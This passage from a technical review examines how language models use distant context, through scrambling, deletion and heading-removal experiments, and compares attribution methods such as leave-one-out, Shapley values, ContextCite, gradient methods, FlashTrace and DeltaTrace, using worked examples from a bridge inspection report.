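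Longer context also made the models more confident when they were wrong. When a model's top guess was incorrect, the probability of that guess rose with context length and the entropy of the predictive distribution fell. The researchers warn that some of the fall in perplexity may come from this confidence rather than from better use of the text. For example, if a model's top guess is right and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the loss falls by 0.15 nats, even if the model has learned nothing specific from the distant text. But higher confidence tends to raise the loss when the top guess is wrong, so it can lower the average loss only if the model was underconfident before.

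### Scrambling the context of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the retraining experiment on current large models, probably partly because training a separate model for each kind of damage is expensive. The newer studies damage the context only at test time.

The closest match is by Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, who used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten collections of text and speech in seven languages. The target was a 30-token passage in the middle of each document. Barenholtz gave the model between 0 and 1,024 tokens of earlier text, in the original order or in a random order, and calculated how much each additional stretch of text lowered perplexity per token. The difference between the two orders is

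$$P(d) = m_{\text{intact}}(d) - m_{\text{shuffled}}(d)$$

where $m(d)$ is the fall in perplexity for each token added at distance $d$. Across the ten collections, $P(d)$ was roughly proportional to $1/d$. A token 500 positions back therefore adds about a tenth as much as one 50 positions back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 positions back as between 10 and 100, so the two stretches contribute about equally in total. If one measures loss in nats instead of perplexity, the decline is somewhat steeper, and the more distant stretch contributes about two thirds as much as the nearer one.

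Barenholtz also shuffled the order of whole sentences. This worsened predictions mostly when the shuffled text was within about 100 tokens of the target, and almost not at all when it was further back, but keeping each sentence intact still helped at long distances. O'Connor and Andreas found much the same with retrained models, so the result probably isn't just an effect of unfamiliar input.

The size of $P(d)$ is harder to interpret, because Barenholtz shuffled tokens rather than words. Shuffling tokens can break a name like "Valdrin" into scattered fragments. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a mathematics problem from a scrambled version of the reasoning that led to it. They scored between 62% and 90% when the words were shuffled, but when the tokens were shuffled, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 1.3% and GPT-OSS 120B scored 3.3%. Finding an answer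 in reasoning is easier in some ways than predicting ordinary prose, but the comparison suggests that part of the benefit Barenholtz attributes to order comes from keeping words whole.

As a check, Barenholtz made the same measurement on sequences of random tokens, and $P(d)$ was near zero. This rules out some faults in the method, but it can't show how much of the effect in real text comes from unfamiliar input, because random tokens are no more unfamiliar after shuffling than before.

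Another of Barenholtz's experiments removed one sentence at a time from English fiction and talks. Removing a sentence within 32 tokens of the target made the prediction worse in about 90% of cases, compared with 55 to 60% for sentences more than 500 tokens away. Removing an irrelevant sentence would make the prediction worse about half the time, so the long-range figure is only a little above chance. Only the first one or two sentences in the fiction passages mattered more than their distance would predict, and the extra effect was small. These sentences may introduce characters who appear again later.

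### Headings, punctuation and paragraph breaks

Removing headings is a far milder change than scrambling words, because it leaves the sentences intact, and it tests a much more specific feature. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, prepared novels and essays in three versions: one with chapter headings in Markdown, which marks a heading with number signs, one with the same headings on plain lines, and one with no headings. Five models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights then predicted the same passages of prose in each version. The comparison without headings used only the twelve works whose headings were bare labels such as "CHAPTER IV.", so that deleting them did not also remove informative titles.

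Deleting the headings raised the loss in all five models, but only by 0.0002 to 0.0006 nats per byte. (A byte is about one English character.) The effect is larger at the start of a chapter. When Freeburg ran Qwen3 1.7B over the whole of *Moby-Dick*, deleting the headings raised the loss by 0.034 nats per byte (about 0.15 nats per token) over the first 16 tokens after each deleted heading. The increase fell to 0.003 nats per byte between tokens 65 and 256 and was not measurable after about 1,000 tokens. In a second book, the increase started higher and fell in a similar way. The headings in *Moby-Dick* include titles, such as "Loomings", so some of the increase there may come from the lost titles.

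Replacing a Markdown heading with a plain line made no measurable difference to how much the five models gained from a longer context, so the cue is apparently the heading itself rather than the number signs. But Freeburg compared the versions only on predictions of ordinary prose, so the results don't show how earlier headings affect later ones. In the bridge report, "1. Scope" and "2. Findings" might help much more in predicting the "3" than in predicting the sentences below it.

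There is less evidence on other kinds of layout. No published study appears to have measured how deleting list markers affects next-token loss. The closest experiment on paragraph breaks, in *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), inserted a bare paragraph break every 300 tokens while a model was generating text. The breaks hardly changed a judge's ratings of the text, whereas introducing a new subject raised the ratings for surprise and connection. But the experiment added breaks instead of removing them, and ratings of finished text could easily fail to reflect a change in the predictions around each break.

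Punctuation has a clearer effect, at least on test scores. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, removed it from the input of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on MMLU, a set of short multiple-choice questions, and by 3 to 5 points on BABILong, where the model must find facts scattered through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Removing common function words lowered BABILong accuracy by 4 to 9 points. Removing only "a", "an" and "the" left Llama 3 8B's BABILong score practically unchanged, although the paper's abstract lists articles among the tokens whose removal consistently hurts performance.

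Deleting a comma or a full stop may also remove information about earlier text that the model would have stored at that token. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the earlier text from the hidden states at a single token. It worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns, so these tokens seem to hold a lot of information about what came before them. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly by setting hidden states to zero. GPT-2 could still answer questions when almost every hidden state in its later layers was zero, except those at full stops and question marks. The results for DeepSeek and Gemma models were weaker and varied from layer to layer, so this may not be a general property of language models.

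Deletion also moves the remaining words closer together. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) separated this effect from the loss of the words, using small models and a test of grammar. Blocking attention to and from function words kept the other words in their original positions, while deleting the function words closed the gaps. Deletion hurt performance more overall, which suggests that the models also used the positions of the missing words. This is compatible with O'Connor and Andreas's finding that distant function words matter little, because the grammar test depends on words within a single sentence, and O'Connor and Andreas always left the most recent text intact.

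### Lost information and unfamiliar input

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, illustrate how much unfamiliar input can distort a result. They removed all the nouns from short reasoning tests and gave the damaged versions to eight large language models. In one test, MNLI, a model classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the questions when the text was intact, but to 87% when the nouns were removed. By plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing. When the researchers corrected for the bias by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest, that figure rose to 49%. A good part of the apparent loss had therefore come from a shift towards one answer rather than from missing information.

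A similar shift could affect next-token prediction in long documents. After 500 scrambled words, a model may raise the probability that the next words will be scrambled too. Its loss on the intact text that follows would then go up even if the scrambled words still contained all the information needed to predict it. O'Connor and Andreas's retrained models could learn to avoid this mistake because a special token always marked where the intact text began. The same problem affects attribution methods that delete words to measure their importance.

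Cutting text off can also cause problems, because it changes the length of the context as well as its content. *Learning from Context* (2026) therefore compares cutting with shuffling. In one example, the context is "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the". Cutting keeps only the last four tokens, "put it in the". Shuffling keeps those four tokens and the opening "The" in place but reorders the words between them. This preserves the length and the vocabulary, so it avoids some side effects of cutting, although the result is still odd English.

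Deleting important words may have little effect if the remaining text contains other clues to the answer. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, the models that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 70% of their advantage on MNLI after the nouns were removed, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. MNLI questions often contain giveaway wording, such as a negative word in a sentence that contradicts the first, which a model can still use without the nouns. ANLI's writers had tried to avoid such wording.

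Experiments that delete or scramble text mostly report one average for a whole collection, which doesn't show which earlier words affected a particular prediction. Vakilian and colleagues' minimal context length is calculated for each prediction, but it measures only how much recent text is enough. Nouns may carry most of the usable information in Wikipedia articles, but the line break after "winter and to" in the bridge report depends on the lengths of the lines above it, which a list of nouns would not preserve. Even if nouns are what matters for predicting "scour", an average doesn't show whether the model relied on "bridge", "piers", "stones" or all three. Finding out requires a separate score for each earlier word, calculated for that prediction.

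## How attribution methods trace a prediction to earlier words

An attribution method scores each token, sentence or longer passage in the context by how much it contributed to one prediction. Some methods delete text and rerun the model to see how the prediction changes. Others estimate the effect of a small change to each token, or pass credit for the prediction backwards through the network.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a prediction, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. Suppose a chatbot misreads the bridge report's list item about pier 4 and writes that pier 3 has loose stones. Nothing in the report supports this, so a corroborative method might find no source, but a contributive method should point to the item about pier 4. The methods below are all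 contributive.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the change in the log probability of a response when one part of the context is missing. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i)$$

where $C$ is the context, $s_i$ is the deleted part and $R$ is the response. The response can be one token or a whole answer, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

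The prediction of "Valdrin" after the last "Teresa" in the bridge report would be easy to trace if section 2 said "She found no cracks", because the surname would then appear earlier only in the report's first sentence. If deleting the first sentence lowers the probability of "Valdrin" from 0.80 to 0.10, the first sentence's score is ln 0.80 − ln 0.10 = 2.08 nats.

Some methods use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of log probability. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, so the score on this scale is ln 4 − ln (1/9) = 3.58. Statisticians call the log-odds the logit of a probability, but this differs from the logit that a model computes for a token before the softmax. The choice of scale matters most when the probability is close to 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is only 0.10 nats of log probability, but 2.40 in log-odds.

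Leave-one-out needs one run of the model on the full context and another for each deleted sentence. AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts that reduce this computation. The first is to store and reuse the keys and values of earlier sentences. In these models, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so deleting the 40th sentence doesn't change the keys and values of the first 39. Reusing them saves about half of the computation and leaves the scores the same.

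The second shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first by deleting each in turn, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs with high scores. With 10 paragraphs of 5 sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out takes 51 runs. If only the top two paragraphs are kept, the shortcut takes 11 runs on the full text and 11 on a text a fifth as long. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The paragraph scores and these sums had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

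The third shortcut is to score the larger model's response with a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion. Combining shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster. However, the scores then show what the smaller model relies on, which may differ from what the larger one relies on. A safer version uses the smaller model only to pick out promising sentences, which the larger model then tests.

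### Lengthening the context one token at a time

Deleting a sentence from the middle of a text leaves a gap, and the gap itself may disturb the prediction. Context length probing, which Cífka and Liutkus (2022) introduced in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, avoids gaps by cutting text only from the start. The model predicts the same token from the last token of the context, then from the last two, and so on up to 1,023. The method compares each predictive distribution $P_c$, from the last $c$ tokens, with the distribution $P_{\max}$ from the longest context. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

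$$D(c) = \sum_w P_{\max}(w) \log \frac{P_{\max}(w)}{P_c(w)}$$

The score of the token $c$ places back is $D(c-1) - D(c)$, the drop in divergence when that token is added to the context. In one of the paper's examples, an owl swoops through a dining room, and several sentences later a character is "mortally afraid of birds". The divergence at "birds" drops sharply once the context is long enough to include "owl" and "swoop".

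Most models have been trained on text that starts in the middle of a document, because developers usually cut training documents into chunks of a fixed length. Scoring every prediction in a document of $N$ tokens also takes only about $N$ overlapping runs, because each run gives a prediction at every position.

A high score means that the token adds something to the text that follows it, though the token might not matter on its own. Some scores are negative, because adding a token can move the prediction away from the one the model makes with the longest context.

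### When two sentences contain the same evidence

In the actual bridge report, the surname appears in two earlier sentences, "Teresa Valdrin inspected the bridge" and "Valdrin found no cracks". Suppose the probability of "Valdrin" is 0.80 if the context includes either sentence or both, and 0.10 if it includes neither. Leave-one-out then gives each sentence a score of zero.

Context length probing assigns all the credit to the later sentence. The method extends the context backwards from "Teresa", so it reaches "Valdrin found no cracks" first, and the divergence drops by 1.36 nats (assuming the other possible words keep their relative probabilities). Adding the earlier sentence then doesn't change the divergence, so that sentence scores zero.

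Shapley values split the credit. They come from game theory, where they are a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a context of $n$ sentences, the Shapley value of sentence $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $S$ runs over every set of sentences that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the log-odds of the response when the context contains only the sentences in $S$. This is the average amount that sentence $i$ adds over all the orders in which one could put the sentences into an empty context. In half of these orders, a given "Valdrin" sentence comes before the other and raises the log-odds by 3.58. In the other half, it comes second and adds nothing. Each sentence therefore gets 1.79, and the two scores add up to 3.58, the effect of deleting both.

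Shapley values alone can't show that the evidence is duplicated. The two values would also be 1.79 if each sentence independently added 1.79, or if the model needed both sentences to make the prediction. It is useful to calculate leave-one-out scores as well, because they differ in these three cases. Each score would be 1.79 if the effects are independent, 3.58 if the model needs both sentences, and zero if either is enough.

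The drawback is the number of runs required. The bridge report has five sentences before the one being predicted, counting the list as part of the sentence that introduces it, so an exact calculation takes 2⁵ = 32 runs. For 98 sentences, it would take about 3 × 10²⁹ runs, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of the possible sets or replace the language model with something simpler.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler predictor. For every token in the context, the method stores a vector that represents the text just before it, for example from the start of the sentence. To explain a token of the response, it makes a vector for the text leading up to that token and finds the most similar stored vectors. It then predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens that followed those stretches of text, with closer matches counting for more. A set of context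 tokens has a value of 1 if the correct token wins the vote and 0 otherwise. For this predictor, an algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values in time proportional to $N^2$ instead of $2^N$.

With this design, a context token can help predict the correct token only if the two are identical. Earlier occurrences of "Valdrin" can get positive scores, but "Teresa" can't, even though it helps to identify the matching passage. For "scour", which has not appeared before, nothing in the report can get a positive score. TokenShapley is therefore suited to direct cues but misses evidence about topic or layout. Its scores also describe the substitute predictor, which may not rely on the same text as the language model.

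### Deleting random sets of sentences

ContextCite estimates a score for every sentence from a fairly small number of runs of the model itself:

1. For each run, keep or delete every sentence at random, with equal probability. Write the choices as a list $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
2. Run the model on the remaining text and calculate $g(v)$, the log-odds of the original response.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from $v$. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

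The third step uses LASSO, a form of regression that chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_k \big(g(v_k) - b - w \cdot v_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first sum is the squared prediction error over all the runs. The second penalizes large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues predict log-odds because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and a linear model's output can fall outside that range.

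In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights, one per sentence, from 32 runs. LASSO often can if only a few sentences matter, which was usually the case in tests on summaries and answers to questions. In the Antarctica example, 32 runs were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about as much as the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fit well.

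A linear model fits duplicated evidence less well. For the two "Valdrin" sentences, the best weights without the penalty are 1.79 each, the same as the Shapley values. But the fitted model's log-odds are wrong by 0.90 for every combination of the two sentences. When only one is present, for example, it predicts a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.80.

The problem gets worse with more copies. If the surname appears in $n$ sentences and any one is enough for the prediction, a given sentence matters only in runs that delete all the others. Without the LASSO penalty, its weight is $3.58 / 2^{n-1}$, while its Shapley value is $3.58 / n$. With five copies, these are 0.22 and 0.72. With ten copies, the weight is 0.007, which the penalty would almost certainly reduce to zero. ContextCite could therefore give a weight of zero to every occurrence of a name repeated throughout a long document, even if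 the prediction depends on it completely. Deleting all the occurrences together would reveal this dependence.

### Using slopes instead of deletions

Gradient methods can score every token with one forward run and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how quickly the output changes with each number along the way. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the result is a slope for each entry of each token's embedding. A simple way to turn the slopes into a score is input times gradient:

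$$\text{score}_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $z$ is the logit of the predicted word. The score estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

This estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, but it often doesn't. Suppose the evidence for a surname enters some part of the network as a number $a$, and the output of that part is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, a curve that levels off at 1. If removing the evidence lowers $a$ from 6 to 0, the output falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at $a = 6$, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.015.

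Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope over a whole path. The path goes in a straight line from a blank baseline $x'$, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t}\big(x' + s\,(x - x')\big)\, ds$$

The token scores add up to the difference between the logit for the real input and the logit for the baseline. In practice, approximating the integral takes tens of steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The inputs along the path are also blends of real and blank embeddings that don't correspond to any actual text and that the model never saw in training.

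Duplicated evidence can cause the same flattening as in the example above. When one mention of "Valdrin" is enough to support the prediction, the slopes for both mentions may be close to zero. Integrated gradients are less likely to miss them, because the method starts with both mentions blank and gradually restores them together.

### Scoring the word, the distribution or the confidence

Most gradient methods explain a single number, usually the logit or log probability of one word. Liu and colleagues designed Jacobian Scopes to explain other aspects of a prediction at the same cost. If $y$ is the last token's final hidden state, the influence of token $t$ is

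$$\text{influence}_t = \lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

The matrix $J_t$ contains the slope of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of the token's embedding. The vector $v$ selects a direction, and the token's influence is proportional to the farthest that a tiny change of fixed size in its embedding could move $y$ in that direction. Calculating the whole matrix would take thousands of backward passes in a large model. But $v^{\top} J_t$ is the gradient of one number, $v \cdot y$, so a single backward pass gives every token's influence.

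The Semantic Scope measures influence on the logit of one chosen word. That logit is $v \cdot y$, where $v$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. In one test sentence, the method traced the prediction "liberal" to the earlier word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

The Fisher Scope measures influence on the whole predictive distribution. It is useful when several continuations are reasonable, as after "place new" in the bridge report, where "rock", "stone" or "concrete" would all make sense. The obvious approach would be to take the gradient of the KL divergence between the original distribution and a slightly changed one, but this is always zero. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and a curve is flat at its minimum. The Fisher Scope uses the curvature there instead, which is given by the matrix

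$$F = W^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities. The vector $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the distribution most. Using only this direction ignores smaller effects in other directions.

The Temperature Scope measures how much each token influences the model's confidence. If $y$ becomes longer without changing direction, all the logits grow by the same factor and the most likely word becomes more likely. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first word a probability of 0.67, and doubling them raises this to 0.87. The method sets $v$ to $y$ divided by its own length, so the scores show which tokens affect the length of $y$.

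The influence is the length of a vector, so it is never negative, and a token that makes "Valdrin" less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. The scores also measure the effect of only tiny changes to the embeddings, so, like input times gradient, they can miss evidence on the flat part of a curve.

### Tracing long responses through the model's own reasoning

Many chatbots write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The answer usually follows from the last few lines of reasoning, so most of the credit goes to the model's own words rather than the prompt. This is another case of duplicated evidence, because the reasoning repeats facts from the prompt. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen-3 8B with AttnLRP, an existing method that passes credit backwards through the layers. The prompt received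 19% of the credit when the model answered directly, but only 7% when it reasoned first. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% by credit fell from 26% to 9%.

Their own method, FlashTrace, uses the fact that each hidden state is a sum of vectors. Through one attention head, source token $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij} u_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $u_j$ is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix. FlashTrace scores a contribution $z$ to a sum $y$ by how much smaller the sum would be without it:

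$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y$ is (3, −1) and $z$ is (2, 0), removing $z$ reduces the norm from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) works against the sum but scores zero, so FlashTrace can't show that a token opposed a response.

To explain a span of many tokens, FlashTrace adds up their vectors and scores contributions to the total. The contribution of source token $j$ to a span $S$ is

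$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} u_j = u_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The slow part to compute, $u_j$, doesn't depend on the position $i$, so FlashTrace calculates it only once per source token. Explaining a span of 5,000 tokens took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. Explaining each token separately with integrated gradients can take over 10 hours. But adding vectors from different positions may hide some effects, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out.

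To get from the answer back to the prompt, FlashTrace works in hops. The first hop divides the credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning. The second hop explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first. With $w_I^{(k)}$ for the prompt's scores in hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ for the share that went to the reasoning, the final scores after $K$ extra hops are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j\Big) w_I^{(k)}$$

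Suppose the first hop gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second hop traces 40% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt then receives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46% of the credit. Pan and colleagues found that one extra hop was usually enough. Walker and Ewetz had already passed credit through earlier generated text in a similar way in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), but their method works sentence by sentence and needs much more computation.

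FlashTrace measures how much each token contributed to what the model computed. It doesn't rerun the model without the token to see what changes. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it may underestimate a token that mattered because it changed where a head attended. One example of such a token is the "Teresa" in section 1 of the bridge report, which helps a head find the surname but doesn't supply it.

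### Dividing an exact difference

DeltaTrace combines a deletion with a backward pass. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model on the original input and on a masked version, in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each context token they want to explain. The response stays the same in both runs. The difference in its log probability is

$$\Delta F = \log p(R \mid \text{original}) - \log p(R \mid \text{masked})$$

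If masking both "Valdrin" sentences lowers the surname's probability from 0.80 to 0.10, $\Delta F$ is 2.08 nats. DeltaTrace divides this amount among the masked tokens. Duplicated evidence can't make all the scores zero, because the method masks both copies together.

An ordinary backward pass couldn't divide the difference exactly, because it uses tangent slopes. A tangent touches a curve at one point, while a secant passes through two. For an operation that turns $a$ into $h = f(a)$, with the subscript 1 for the original run and 0 for the masked run, the two slopes are

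$$\text{tangent: } f'(a_1) \qquad\qquad \text{secant: } \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

In the earlier example, where $a$ falls from 6 to 0, the tangent slope is 0.0025, while the secant slope is 0.498 / 6 = 0.083. Multiplying the secant slope by 6 gives the true change of 0.498.

Attention needs an extra rule because the weights and the values can both change. Suppose a head's attention weight on a token is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.8 in the original, and one entry of the token's value vector is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. Their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity:

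$$\underbrace{0.5 \times 2}_{\text{change in value}} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.6}_{\text{change in weight}} = 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2$$

Tangent slopes at the original input would give 0.8 × 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4, which is too much.

Working back through the whole network with such rules gives a combined slope $m_i$ for each masked token. Multiplying this by the change in the token's embedding, $\Delta e_i$, gives its share:

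$$A_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

A token with a positive share supported the response, and one with a negative share opposed it. The shares are in nats and can be summed to score a name, a sentence or a passage. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It can also explain a long response as a whole, so a fact in the prompt gets credit for its effect on both the reasoning and the answer.

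The total is exact, but how it is divided depends on the rules. In the attention example, changing the value first and the weight second would give shares of 0.4 and 1.8, while the opposite order would give 1.6 and 0.6. Both pairs add up to 2.2, and DeltaTrace uses their average. A token's share therefore does not measure the effect of deleting only that token. The masked input may also contain long runs of end-of-sequence tokens, so part of the difference could come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of information.

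### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a score measures | Cost | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length probing | What a token adds to the text after it | About one run per token in the document, for all predictions | Token |
| Leave-one-out | The effect of deleting one part and keeping the rest | One run per part, plus one; AttriBoT reduces this | Usually sentence or paragraph |
| Shapley values | The average effect over all orders of adding the parts | $2^n$ runs for $n$ parts | Any |
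| TokenShapley | A Shapley value for a simpler predictor | A search of stored vectors, with no deletion runs | Token |
| ContextCite | The average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing | A chosen number of runs, such as 32 | Usually sentence |
| Input times gradient, Jacobian Scopes | Sensitivity to tiny changes in a token's embedding | One forward run and one backward pass | Token |
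| Integrated gradients | A share of the difference from a blank input | Tens of forward runs and backward passes | Token |
| FlashTrace | A share in the vectors that produced the response | About one forward run per hop | Token |
| DeltaTrace | A share of the difference from a masked input | Two forward runs and one backward pass | Token, with exact sums for sentences and passages |

The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Leave-one-out, ContextCite and context length probing need only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, so they can work without its weights. FlashTrace, DeltaTrace and the gradient methods need access to the model's internal calculations.

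All of these methods score pieces of text, but some cues, such as the line width in the bridge report, don't belong to any one piece. Deleting one full line leaves others of the same width, so that line's leave-one-out score for a later line break would probably be close to zero. Deleting a word inside a line would change the width being tested. Even if a method gave high scores to the earlier line breaks, the scores would not show whether the model had used the line width or just the presence of line breaks. Rewrapping the report at 40 characters and comparing the predictions would be a better test.

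## What attribution finds in long inputs and when its scores mislead

An attribution score describes one prediction. To find out which kinds of words matter in general, researchers score many predictions and look for what the top-scoring words have in common.

### Associated words and repeated names

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, measured how much each context token contributes to the predictions of OPT, a model with 125 million weights, on English news, broadcasts, telephone conversations and other texts. Their method splits the final logits into a share for each context token and a remainder that belongs to no token. A token's score is the drop in the next word's log probability when they subtract that token's share. For each of about 163,000 predicted words, they took the context word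 with the highest score and used regression to see which relationships between the two words were associated with high scores.

The best predictor was word association, which they measured with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words, such as "wedding" and "groom", occur together than chance would predict. A pair that occurs together eight times as often has a PMI of 3 bits. Attribution scores were higher for word pairs with higher PMI, whether it was measured between neighbouring words or within the same document. Grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object, explained less additional variation in the scores, and coreference, where two expressions refer to the same person or thing, explained very little. But a relationship that few word pairs have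 can't explain much of the overall variation, even if it matters a lot when it occurs.

Oh and Schuler therefore tested coreference separately. When the model predicted a singular name for someone or something already mentioned, the top-scoring word was part of an earlier mention in 61% of cases, compared with 23% for a simple rule that picks the most recent word of the same type. For personal pronouns, the top-scoring word was part of an earlier mention in only 27% of cases, compared with 37% for the simple rule. Names probably did better than pronouns because of repetition, since about 69% of the names repeated the main word of an earlier mention. So in the bridge report, the first "Valdrin" should get a high score for a later "Valdrin", but perhaps not for "she".

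The top-scoring words also matched grammatical links more often than random words did (56% against 29%). The match was closest for adjectives with their nouns and for compound nouns, which are also strongly associated pairs, so association may explain much of this result. Verbs and their direct objects are an exception, since they matched in 70% of cases despite weak association.

Among the top-scoring words, those further back tended to have higher scores. This doesn't show that distant words matter more in general, because a distant word was included only if it scored higher than every nearer word. The model was also very small, and larger models may rely more on grammar and coreference.

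### Recurring and random number series

Some cues are patterns rather than words. Liu and colleagues used Jacobian Scopes to study how Llama 3.2 1B continues a list of two-digit numbers. One list came from the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions keep returning to similar patterns without repeating exactly. The numbers that most influenced the model's confidence were in earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. This fits a proposal that language models forecast such series by finding the earlier stretch that best matches the latest one and continuing the series the same way.

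Another list followed Brownian motion, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The influence came mostly from recent values. This makes sense, because older values help predict the next one only by showing the typical size of a step.

The first numbers in the random series also had high scores. The researchers put this down to attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. A high score can therefore reflect the model's tendency to attend to early tokens rather than useful information in the text. These results come from case studies, not averages over many series, and the scores explain the model's confidence rather than the value it predicted.

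### Two ways to test the scores

In a deletion test, researchers remove or mask the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the probability of the response falls. In a recovery test, they insert the evidence for an answer into a long text and check whether the inserted words get the highest scores.

Liang and colleagues used both to compare DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 examples, using the model Qwen3 8B. The tasks included looking up several keys in a long text, finding several values stored under one key, following a chain of variables, combining facts from different passages, and solving mathematics problems.

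Their deletion test replaces the source tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and recalculates the probability of the same response after each step. The result is the area under the probability curve, with the probability scaled to 1 for the original input and 0 for the fully masked input. A straight-line fall would give 0.5. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better.

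| Task | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence recovered, FlashTrace | Evidence recovered, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 0.0682 | 0.0723 | 46% | 67% |
| Four keys | 0.1134 | 0.1448 | 40% | 47% |
| Eight keys | 0.3519 | 0.4286 | 8% | 14% |
| Two values of one key | 0.0686 | 0.0597 | 53% | 78% |
| Eight values of one key | 0.1828 | 0.1159 | 20% | 25% |
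| Mathematics problems | 0.3487 | 0.2321 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of the 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the best on the other three, which required several keys. With eight keys, two other methods also beat DeltaTrace. On a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on nine tasks but again lost on all three multi-key tasks.

The recovery figures in the table are the percentage of the planted text that each method ranked in the top 10% of tokens. Picking 10% of tokens at random would recover about 10% of that text, so with eight keys DeltaTrace was only slightly better than chance and FlashTrace slightly worse. Three methods that rerun the model on altered input each recovered less than 1%.

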